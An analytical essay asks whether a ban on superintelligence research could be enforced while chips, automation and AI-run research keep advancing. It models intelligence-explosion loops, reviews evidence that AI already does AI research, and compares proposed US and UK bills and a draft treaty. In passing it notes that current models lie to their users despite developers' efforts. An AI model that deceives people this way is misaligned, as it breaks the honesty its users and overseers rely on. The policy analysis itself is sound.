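# Enforcing a ban on research toward superhuman AI while other technology advances

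## The argument that a ban would fail, and what enforcement means

In 1993, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological progress. He expected progress after that point to be too fast for people to predict or control. The kind of machine that would most directly bring about the Singularity is now called superintelligence, or ASI, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks.

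Proposals to ban superhuman AI have moved from fiction into politics. In late 2025 tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and other people signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. That November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) set out a draft treaty, and legislators have written bills with similar aims. An older objection to all these proposals is that much of the progress toward superintelligence comes from ordinary advances in chips, manufacturing and automation, which would be too damaging for any government to stop.

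### Good and Vinge

The idea of runaway machine intelligence comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

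I. J. Good's 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" did not call for a ban. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though it also concedes that the human race might become redundant. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but this did not happen.

B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people can make human brains more easily by having children. Good replied in the paper that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. If he was right, a law that permits human-level machines but forbids anything above them would leave developers very close to being able to build a forbidden one. Good also expected that,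 by about 1980, the feats of people working closely with computers would encourage large grants for further development. If so, useful, unthreatening computing would help bring in the money for developing an ultraintelligent machine.

Vinge (1993) took up the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium that March. He listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could do so together with their users, the link between a person and a computer could become so close that the person counts as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware. Hardware had improved steadily for decades, and based on that trend Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arose before 2005 or after 2030.

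Vinge's section "Can the Singularity be Avoided?" begins with reasons why it might never happen. Perhaps machines cannot think, as the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued. Or perhaps single neurons compute far more than most people suppose, in which case the computers of the early 1990s fell short of the brain by as much as a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work that increasingly complex hardware requires. The world would have very powerful machines but no runaway progress. Vinge thus concedes that the runaway depends on automating design.

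He then asks whether people could deliberately stop it, and answers that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He writes that progress toward it would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He recalls the law in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* against building "a machine in the form of the mind of man", but argues that every advance in automation brings such a compelling economic, military or even artistic advantage that laws or customs against such things merely ensure that someone else gets them first.

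Vinge's reply concerns every advance in automation, so it is an argument against a general halt, meaning a restriction on broad technological progress whatever its purpose. It has less force against a narrow ban, which prohibits only research and development aimed at, or leading directly to, superintelligence. (The law in *Dune* is wider than a narrow ban, since it forbids machines that imitate the human mind whether or not they surpass it.) A country might refuse to give up automation and still be willing to give up superintelligence. Vinge therefore needs a further claim, that automation leads to superhuman intelligence anyway. He makes a version of this claim later in the paper, under the heading "intelligence amplification". Better networks, interfaces and decision aids raise what people and computers can do together. He observes that this work goes on naturally and that in most cases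 its developers do not recognise it for what it is. A law against *aiming* at superhuman intelligence does not apply to developers who have no such aim. Their work is adjacent research, meaning permitted work that makes the prohibited thing easier to build.

It is also unclear who the "someone else" would be if every government banned the research. It could be a government that signs and cheats, one that changes its mind, or a private group that no government finds. Vinge does not discuss inspection or detection, so later writers have had to address them.

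### The argument as numbered premises

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's reasoning more exactly, as a short chain of premises leading to the conclusion that superintelligence will exist within centuries, "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Defeaters include disasters, disinclination and active prevention, such as a ban. Chalmers thinks it entirely possible that governments will attempt such prevention by legal, financial and military means, but he doubts that it could succeed indefinitely.

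The case against a ban amounts to the claim that the ban would fail. The argument combines points from Vinge and later writers, and it has five premises.

1. General technological progress feeds the feedback loop, the process in which better technology speeds up the work that produces still better technology.
2. A narrow ban leaves general progress running.
3. Nobody can stop general progress itself.
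4. Violations of a narrow ban would go undetected.
5. Rivals gain too much from superintelligence, or from the steps toward it, to comply.

Conclusion: a ban on research toward superintelligence fails, or at best delays it.

A ban could fail in at least two ways, which depend on different premises. In the first, the ban works initially, but adjacent research keeps lowering the cost of the forbidden project until a group too small to attract notice can afford it. This requires cheaper technology, poor detection, and just one group with a motive. In the second, a major power refuses to sign, or signs and withdraws, and builds superintelligence openly. Rivalry is enough to cause this if the country is already near the frontier, since it then needs neither secrecy nor cheaper hardware. A defender of the ban has to answer both possibilities, and good inspectors address only the first.

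AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* reports a concern raised by Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, two critics of a long ban. As technology gets cheaper, research might move to places with fewer regulations while algorithms improve, until a personal computer is enough for AI of human-level generality. Enforcing the ban would then require a global police state. This argument suggests that enforcement would take more severe measures over time, not that it would be impossible.

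The story about open rivalry is more common among people with power over the outcome. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent superhuman AI, because prevention would only raise the chance that a foreign power built it first. In January 2026 Dario Amodei made nearly the same case in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and so has a large stake in the answer. He calls stopping the technology, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable" because if one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast, and if all the companies in democratic countries hold back, authoritarian countries will continue. He sees no meaningful enforcement mechanism that could persuade those countries to stop.

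Yet Amodei also wants democracies to deny authoritarian states chips and chip-making equipment. He expects this to delay those states by a few years but not to stop them, since they would eventually make their own chips. His argument and the West Point one both assume that the other side stays free to continue developing AI. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty to remove that freedom, led by the United States and China, with each able to verify compliance for itself. Whether they could get such a treaty is a political question, and they admit that the political will does not exist at present. But the absence of an enforcement mechanism today is weak evidence that nobody could build one.

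Defenders of a ban emphasize how little it would affect. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that most people do not keep dozens of top-of-the-line AI chips at home, and that a ban could leave existing chatbots and self-driving cars alone. This narrow scope makes a ban easier to accept, but defenders who rely on it also concede the second premise, because everything the ban leaves alone can keep improving.

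### Training, compute, algorithms and FLOP

Judging any of this requires a rough idea of how developers make an AI system. The core of the system is a very large set of numbers called weights, with hundreds of billions to trillions of them in the largest systems. Programmers produce the system's behaviour through a process called training, rather than writing it line by line. In training, computers feed the system enormous numbers of examples, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and repeatedly shift the weights slightly to reduce the error.

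Compute is the computing capacity this takes, supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres. One common unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre AI chip introduced in 2022. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the usual measure of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros. According to Scher and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24.

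Algorithms are the methods for laying out the network and adjusting its weights during training. Algorithmic progress means improving these methods so that developers reach the same capability with less compute. A limit set in FLOP therefore does not fix a level of capability. Scher and colleagues, who propose such limits, expect models trained at a given scale when a treaty takes effect to be more capable than models trained at that scale today, so they would restrict research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs. Such research is much harder to police than chips, which inspectors can count, because a better training method may fit in a few pages of text.

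### Four meanings of "enforced"

People who disagree about whether a ban could be enforced often have different standards in mind. Arms-control practice helps to sort these out, starting with verification, the means by which one party gains justified confidence that another is obeying agreed rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes this from enforcement, the response to a discovered violation. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, Ifft (2014) likewise separates whether inspectors can detect illegal activity from who decides that it is illegal and what to do about it. He thinks the response is probably the weakest part of existing regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

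The strictest standard is perfect compliance, under which a ban is enforced only if nobody ever violates it. No arms treaty guarantees this. Ifft writes that verification will never be perfect, and that nobody could certify with complete confidence that no hidden nuclear weapon exists anywhere.

Arms controllers have mostly worked to a looser standard, containment, under which violations happen but stay too small to succeed. The preface to Allan Krass's 1985 study of verification for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute accepts that total certainty is unobtainable and focuses on what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. Ifft similarly distinguishes technical violations, such as a missed reporting deadline, from a "material breach" that defeats the purpose of a treaty. The standard carries over to AI but leaves less room for violations. A few hidden warheads may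 not upset the balance between two large arsenals, but a single covert project, meaning prohibited development done in secret, would defeat the purpose of the ban if it reached superintelligence.

A ban can also succeed by delaying superintelligence for a stated period, even if it later breaks down. This is closest to what Scher and colleagues want, which is to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely. The length matters because Vinge gives no date for his "it will" and Chalmers allows centuries, so a ban that held for thirty years would contradict neither.

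Finally, enforcement can mean that the people and companies under one government's jurisdiction comply, whatever happens abroad. Most ordinary laws are enforced in this sense.

A worked example shows how far these standards can come apart. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Imagine that every country adopts these rules, and that a small firm keeps exactly sixteen H100s in a back room, as it may, and starts training without asking anyone. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. If the firm achieves half of that, its yearly total is

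16 × 0.5 × 10^15 operations per second × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The firm breaks the rules in about two weeks, when it passes 10^22 FLOP, and quite possibly nobody notices. The argument that a ban would fail is therefore correct if enforcement means perfect compliance. But the firm needs four years to reach 10^24 FLOP and sixteen to match the training of DeepSeek-R1, which is far from superintelligence. The ban is therefore working as containment, and by that standard the argument is wrong, at least with today's methods.

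Suppose algorithms improve until a run can achieve what once took a hundred times as much compute. The firm's four-year run would then achieve what once took 10^26 FLOP, and containment would look much less secure. If containment failed in the twelfth year, a government that had promised ten years of delay would have kept its promise, but one that had promised a permanent stop would not.

If only the United States adopted the rules, developers elsewhere could catch up even if every American obeyed them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer might catch up in a couple of years. These estimates measure how long a lead would last. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how far the current frontier is from superintelligence.

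## How chips, automation and AI research feed one another

The case against a ban starts from the premise that general technological progress contributes to a feedback loop in which machines design better machines. Good and Vinge wrote as though there were a single loop. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, divides it into three: AI improves AI software, AI improves chips, and AI and robots build more chips. A ban could stop one of these and leave the others running, so the premise may hold for some kinds of progress and fail for others.

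The case against a ban depends on ordinary technological progress making AI systems more capable, which it can do only through their software or chips. Fast economic growth alone would not be enough. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up, using the economist Robin Hanson's model of a world in which computers running copies of human brains do skilled work. That economy doubles in size within months, yet the model includes no agent smarter than existing people.

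### Three loops

In the software loop, AI systems research training methods, training data and ways of getting more out of a finished model. This produces more capable AI on the same chips, and that AI does the next round of research. The loop closes fully when AI does all the work of the technical staff at a company like OpenAI. Nobody has to build anything physical, so the main delay is training each new model. The loop slows if good ideas become harder to find or researchers run short of chips for experiments.

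In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines TSMC uses. The same number of factories then produces better chips. Developers can use these to train larger systems and run more copies of them, which can do more chip research. But much of the industry's knowledge passes from master to apprentice, leaving little data for training an AI. Many experiments also have to happen in the physical world, and better factory equipment has to be built and installed before it can improve production.

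The chip-production loop increases the number of chips rather than their quality. AI and robots mine and transport raw materials and build and run the factories, and the extra chips help train AI that designs better robots. Automation in Vinge's broad sense matters most in this loop. It is also the hardest loop to close, because it needs robots that can do almost every kind of physical work in a long supply chain, and robotics has advanced more slowly than other areas of AI.

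Davidson and colleagues give rough estimates for each loop. The last column below shows the possible gain in effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it.

| Loop | Time for one cycle | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model, less for changes made after training | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
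| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into factories, about a year to print as many chips as already exist | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

They put the chance at 75% for software and chip technology together, and at 90% for all three. These percentages assume that AI has already taken over the relevant work, and they leave out regulation and conflict, so they are not the odds that a ban would fail.

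The slow loops could matter even if the software loop is too weak to sustain accelerating progress by itself. Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction doubled every two minutes. But about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, and without them the figure was 0.9946, too low for the reaction to sustain itself. If the neutrons released immediately had reached 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, but improvements in chips could similarly push the whole AI feedback process over the threshold, and its pace would then be limited by how fast factories could produce chips. Davidson and colleagues find such a gradual explosion fairly plausible. It would start at about the pace of AI progress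 from 2020 to 2024 and speed up as the delays shrank.

### A model of the software loop

Economists who study research often assume that more researchers speed up progress while each discovery makes the next one harder. Applied to AI that does its own research, this gives

growth rate of A = k (AC)^λ A^(−β).

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, measured by how much AI work developers get from one unit of compute, and C is the amount of compute, so AC is the total supply of AI research labour. The constant k sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If λ were 1, doubling the labour would double the pace, but it is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements become harder to find as A rises.

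If C is fixed, the equation becomes

growth rate of A = k C^λ A^(λ−β).

Growth accelerates only if λ exceeds β, meaning that each improvement adds more to the supply of research labour than to the difficulty of the next improvement. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The ratio λ/β is the number of doublings of output that researchers get from one doubling of input. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for AI software, but the range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes values on both sides of 1, so it is unclear whether growth would accelerate.

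Suppose that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, which gives the central estimate of 1.2, and that the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling then takes about 93% as long as the one before. Ten doublings, which multiply A by about a thousand, take three years and nine months, compared with five years at a steady pace. The next doubling takes three months. Taken literally, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within seven and a half years. It must fail before then, because training runs take time and algorithms cannot improve forever.

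If λ is still 0.6 but β is 1.5, which gives the lowest estimate of 0.4, each doubling takes 1.87 times as long as the one before: six months, then 11, 21 and 39. Ten doublings take about 295 years. AI still does all the research and never stops making progress, but there is no explosion.

### If the law freezes algorithms but not chips

A ban on software research, if everyone obeyed it, would hold A constant. AI systems that already exist could still work on chips. A similar equation describes what happens next, if spending on chips stays the same and better chips gradually replace the old ones:

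growth rate of C = h (AC)^μ C^(−γ).

The constant h and the exponents μ (mu) and γ (gamma) play the same roles for chips as k, λ and β do for algorithms. With A constant, growth accelerates if μ exceeds γ. The historical record favours acceleration more for chips than for software. According to Davidson and colleagues, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has produced roughly five doublings in the number of operations a dollar buys. They expect a lower figure for research labour alone, and a still lower one near physical limits, but probably above 1. If the figure is 2, with μ at 0.5 and γ at 0.25, and the first doubling takes two years, then five doublings, a 32-fold increase, take a little over seven years instead of ten.

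This argument against a software-only ban is weaker than it looks, because the equation assumes that AI does all the chip research. An AI with frozen algorithms can do only the tasks it is already good enough to do. People have to do the rest, and better chips do not increase the number of people. An online discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation group METR, includes a simple example of this limit in programming. If coding takes half of researchers' time and nothing can substitute for the other half, even infinitely fast coding can only double output. Similarly, if frozen AI could do half of chip research, unlimited copies of it would double the pace but could not accelerate it further.

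A ban on new algorithms would not completely stop AI from improving. Davidson and colleagues point out that more compute makes AI more capable even when the software stays the same, because developers can train larger models and let finished models work on a problem for longer. A cap on the size of training runs, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would rule out the larger models, but people could still run permitted models for longer.

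Better chips also make a breakdown of the ban more dangerous. In the model, the pace of algorithm research depends on C^λ, where C is compute. If compute has grown tenfold during the ban and λ is 0.6, research restarts at about four times its old pace. The chip industry could achieve that growth in compute with human engineers and no feedback loop.

### Whether compute limits the software loop

So far the model has used compute only to run AI researchers. Those researchers also need compute for experiments, and a ban that held the number of chips down might starve the software loop even if AI labour became plentiful. A standard equation for combining two inputs makes the disagreement precise:

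research effort = (½X^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

X is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and both start at 1. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. With X fixed, the limit on how far extra labour can raise research effort depends on ρ. The limit is twice the starting level if ρ is −1 and 32 times if ρ is −0.2, and there is no limit if ρ is zero or above. Once effort reaches a limit, only the A^(−β) part of the growth model still changes, so progress fades whatever the value of λ.

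In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated how easily labour and compute can replace each other in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour could readily replace compute. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, the two were complements, so a shortage of compute would hold research back. The study doesn't settle the question, because the data cover only four companies and the result depends on one assumption about experiments.

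Davidson (2025) argued in a separate essay that compute is unlikely to block a software explosion at the start, though it could slow the later stages. Better algorithms let the same experiment run on less compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. In the equation, X therefore grows along with A. More capable researchers can also choose more informative experiments. His argument works if small experiments, or ones that need less and less compute, are good enough, but it is much weaker if the experiments that matter are always about as large as the chips allow.

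*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) presents evidence both for and against the view that compute limits AI research. Scher cites an investigation of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the capacity of fewer than eight H100s. But the Google researchers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer have said that many ideas do well in small experiments and then fail at larger scale. Scher also cites work showing that several of the most important innovations vary in benefit with the scale of training. He thinks nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research. A reasonable reading is that compute limits researchers' ability to test ideas more than their ability to come up with them.

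*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes how OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026 after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work the company analysed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI's researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips, as one would expect if compute were scarce. A narrow ban could similarly move chips quickly from forbidden research to adjacent research that remained legal.

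### How much AI research AI already does

AI has begun to do some of the research that improves AI, though people still make many of the important decisions. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

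Agents' success varies widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' judgement. In interviews, they credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about the main stage of training for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests that people's share of the work is shrinking even where they had seemed hardest to replace.

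Task success does not measure progress itself, because agents could finish thousands of tasks while the work they cannot do still delays progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring progress. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That guess is much less secure than the measured rise in scores, because there was no control group and Anthropic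 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Even a secure figure of 1.9 would not show that λ exceeds β, because AI that doubled the pace of research just once, with no further effect, would produce the same figure. To show that an explosion was under way, METR would have to find that AI was making successive improvements arrive faster and faster, after accounting for extra chips and staff. Researchers also disagree about how close full automation is. Owen answers "No" in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the relevant abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The present evidence therefore supports a strong effect of AI on AI research but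 does not settle whether that effect will compound.

### AI in chip design

The chip-technology loop has also started, from a lower base. OpenAI began using GPT-4o in early 2025 to help design Jalapeño, its first chip for running AI models, and published results in November 2026. *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how the models proposed changes to the circuits for adding and multiplying numbers. One change made a multiplier about 15% smaller and cut its delay from two clock cycles to one. OpenAI estimates that the changes together reduced the area of the logic cells by about 13% in one of the chip's two main computing units and by about 10% in the other. Engineers confirmed the improvements in the finished chip.

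OpenAI's models also rewrote the code that describes the circuits of a flagship graphics chip from AMD, one of Nvidia's competitors. The changes improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. That figure is the best result for individual blocks of the chip, although the headline of Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, applies it to the whole design. AMD has already included some of the changes in designs it has sent for manufacture.

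These gains are modest. If an entire chip became 13% smaller, a factory could fit about 15% more chips on the same silicon, and five such gains in a row would roughly double that number. The actual gain is smaller, because the 13% applies only to the logic in one unit. Faster design may matter more. OpenAI says its models did about a year's worth of normal design work in under five months. Suppose that designing a chip takes twelve months and printing a large stock of it takes another twelve. Cutting the design stage to five months shortens the cycle from 24 months to 17, so chips improve about 1.4 times as fast. Further gains in design speed would add less and less, because the factory stage would take up most of the cycle.

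### Which kinds of progress feed the loop

Better AI chips feed the loop more directly than any other technology that a narrow ban might leave alone. Whether people or machines design them, they provide more compute for training, for experiments and for running AI systems that do research. Chipmaking equipment matters nearly as much. Some of it also makes chips for phones and laptops, so improvements intended for those products can lead to better AI chips too.

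General-purpose AI agents also contribute strongly to this feedback loop. A company may sell a coding agent to banks and hospitals, and its own researchers can use the same agent to run experiments, as OpenAI's researchers do with Codex. Work on such a product can therefore be adjacent research.

Robots and factory automation have a weaker effect for now. They could eventually drive the chip-production loop, but only if they can do most of the work of building and supplying a chip factory. Even then, each cycle would take years at first. Automating other work, such as packing boxes, does little for AI unless that work was limiting the supply of chips. Cheaper energy and construction help to the extent that developers are short of data centres.

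Most other technology barely contributes to the loop. A better vaccine, crop or car enters the equations only through the money it brings in. That money can matter. Good predicted that useful computing would attract grants for more ambitious machines, and profits from ordinary AI products can pay for chips. But investors decide where profits go, and they would put much of this money elsewhere if a ban made superintelligence research a crime.

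Vinge's claim about every advance in automation is therefore too broad. The first premise holds for chips, the tools that make them, and AI that can do research, but it is weak for most of the economy. Defenders of a ban have fewer technologies to worry about as a result, but these include some of the most valuable products in the world.

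## What a ban would have to prohibit

The second premise of the case against a ban is that a narrow ban would let general technological progress continue. Whether that includes progress in AI chips, chipmaking tools and AI that can do research depends on which research the ban forbids.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, did not draw a line between prohibited and permitted research. Its conditions of scientific agreement and public support are clear enough for a petition, but a developer could not tell from them whether a particular experiment was legal. Two bills and a draft treaty do draw a line, but in quite different places.

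### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the act would permanently ban building or deploying any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

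Earlier that month the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had described a wider ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of their plans, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A general-purpose model that programmed, wrote and did mathematics as well as a professional might have met that definition. The later definition, as Stan reports it, permits machines that only equal people, which by Good's reckoning are already close to ultraintelligent ones. Dropping the words about easy modification would also let a company train a very capable model, leave out the last stage of training and argue that the unfinished model was legal.

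A ban defined by capability also has a timing problem, because developers can measure what a system does only after they have built it, and nobody can safely test whether a system can destroy humanity. The bill deals with this partly by pausing work on "advanced" systems, those trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

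Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Scher and colleagues observed in 2025 that current models already lied to their users despite their developers' best efforts, so a literal ban on systems capable of deception would cover many existing products. Stan describes a system's ability to modify its own functions as only a warning sign. Much of the bill's scope would depend on which reading the department adopted.

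People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

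### The British bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill drawn up by the campaign group ControlAI on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's full draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can overcome or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes almost the same definition from the bill that Sobel introduced. The definition doesn't compare AI with people, so it would allow a system that outclassed every living mathematician but posed no threat to the state, and it might ban a specialised hacking system that could do nothing except disable police communications.

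Most of the draft concerns precursors, which come in three kinds. Precursor *resources* are measurable inputs, and the home secretary must list compute as one. The largest suppliers would have to record who uses their compute, how much they use, and, if the supplier knows it, for what purpose, but the draft sets no cap. Precursor *skills* are abilities that suggest a system is approaching superintelligence. The draft lists four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. Each counts only if the system can do it without meaningful human direction.

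Precursor *accelerants* are research goals that would make superintelligence significantly easier to build. The home secretary must list automated AI research as one. That category covers AI systems that act with "material autonomy" either to choose research problems, design training methods or run experiments, or to design, test or manufacture hardware intended primarily for AI. ControlAI therefore tries to block part of the chip-technology loop as well as the software loop.

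Under the draft, it is an offence to work on superintelligence or facilitate it, either intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Pursuing an accelerant is an offence by itself. It would be no defence to the intentional offence that the work was meant to bring benefits, followed a voluntary safety code, or was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". Without these exclusions, almost any AI company could say that its real aim was a cure for cancer or a better office assistant.

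The maximum penalty for an individual would be life in prison. A company would risk a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a further daily fine if the offence continued. For a company with £10 billion in turnover, that means up to £1 billion, plus about £1.4 million a day. On conviction, the court would also have to order that the relevant models, code, data and hardware be forfeited and, normally, destroyed.

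This bill also has little prospect of becoming law. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 members of both Houses, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to support it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under a procedure that gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. Out-Law notes that bills from individual members very rarely pass because they lack time and government support. Parliament scheduled the second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. Neither his bill nor the American one had become law by early December 2026.

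### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rely mainly on quantities that inspectors can measure before a dangerous system exists. They would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, begin monitoring them at 10^22 FLOP, and set a limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.

The treaty's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the threshold for the American pause. A thousand H100s would have cost about $31 million in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, they reach 10^22 FLOP in under six hours, 10^24 in about 23 days and 10^25 in about seven and a half months. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B were both trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, so developers could train a similar model during the American pause but not under the treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce dangerous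 abilities. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

The treaty would restrict research that advances AI toward superintelligence or undermines verification. Developers could use only approved methods, perhaps from a published list, in training runs between the two thresholds. The treaty would explicitly exempt safe, specialised applications such as self-driving cars.

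This makes the treaty much broader than a ban on *aiming* at superintelligence. Scher and colleagues hope the research rules will do negligible damage outside AI, but concede that the rules may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". The treaty also works mainly between states. Its penalties begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and can escalate to disrupting a dangerous project.

### Hard cases

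Comparing six kinds of work shows how differently the three texts separate permitted from forbidden research. The entries for the American bill are based on its reported provisions, and future regulations could change many of the entries.

| Work | American bill | British draft | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | Pause on new models at 10^25 operations or more | Legal as a product, but illegal as an autonomous AI researcher | Existing models may run; no new ones above 10^24 FLOP |
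| AI-assisted chip layout | No direct restriction | Illegal for AI chips if the AI has material autonomy | Legal, with tracking of the finished chips |
| More efficient training method | No direct restriction | Legal unless reckless or designed to facilitate superintelligence | Forbidden if it advances general AI |
| Brain-computer interface | Outside the ban | Largely outside the ban | Outside the ban |
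| Robot factory | Outside the ban | Usually legal, but not if AI autonomously makes AI hardware | Legal if its AI is specialised and within the training limits |
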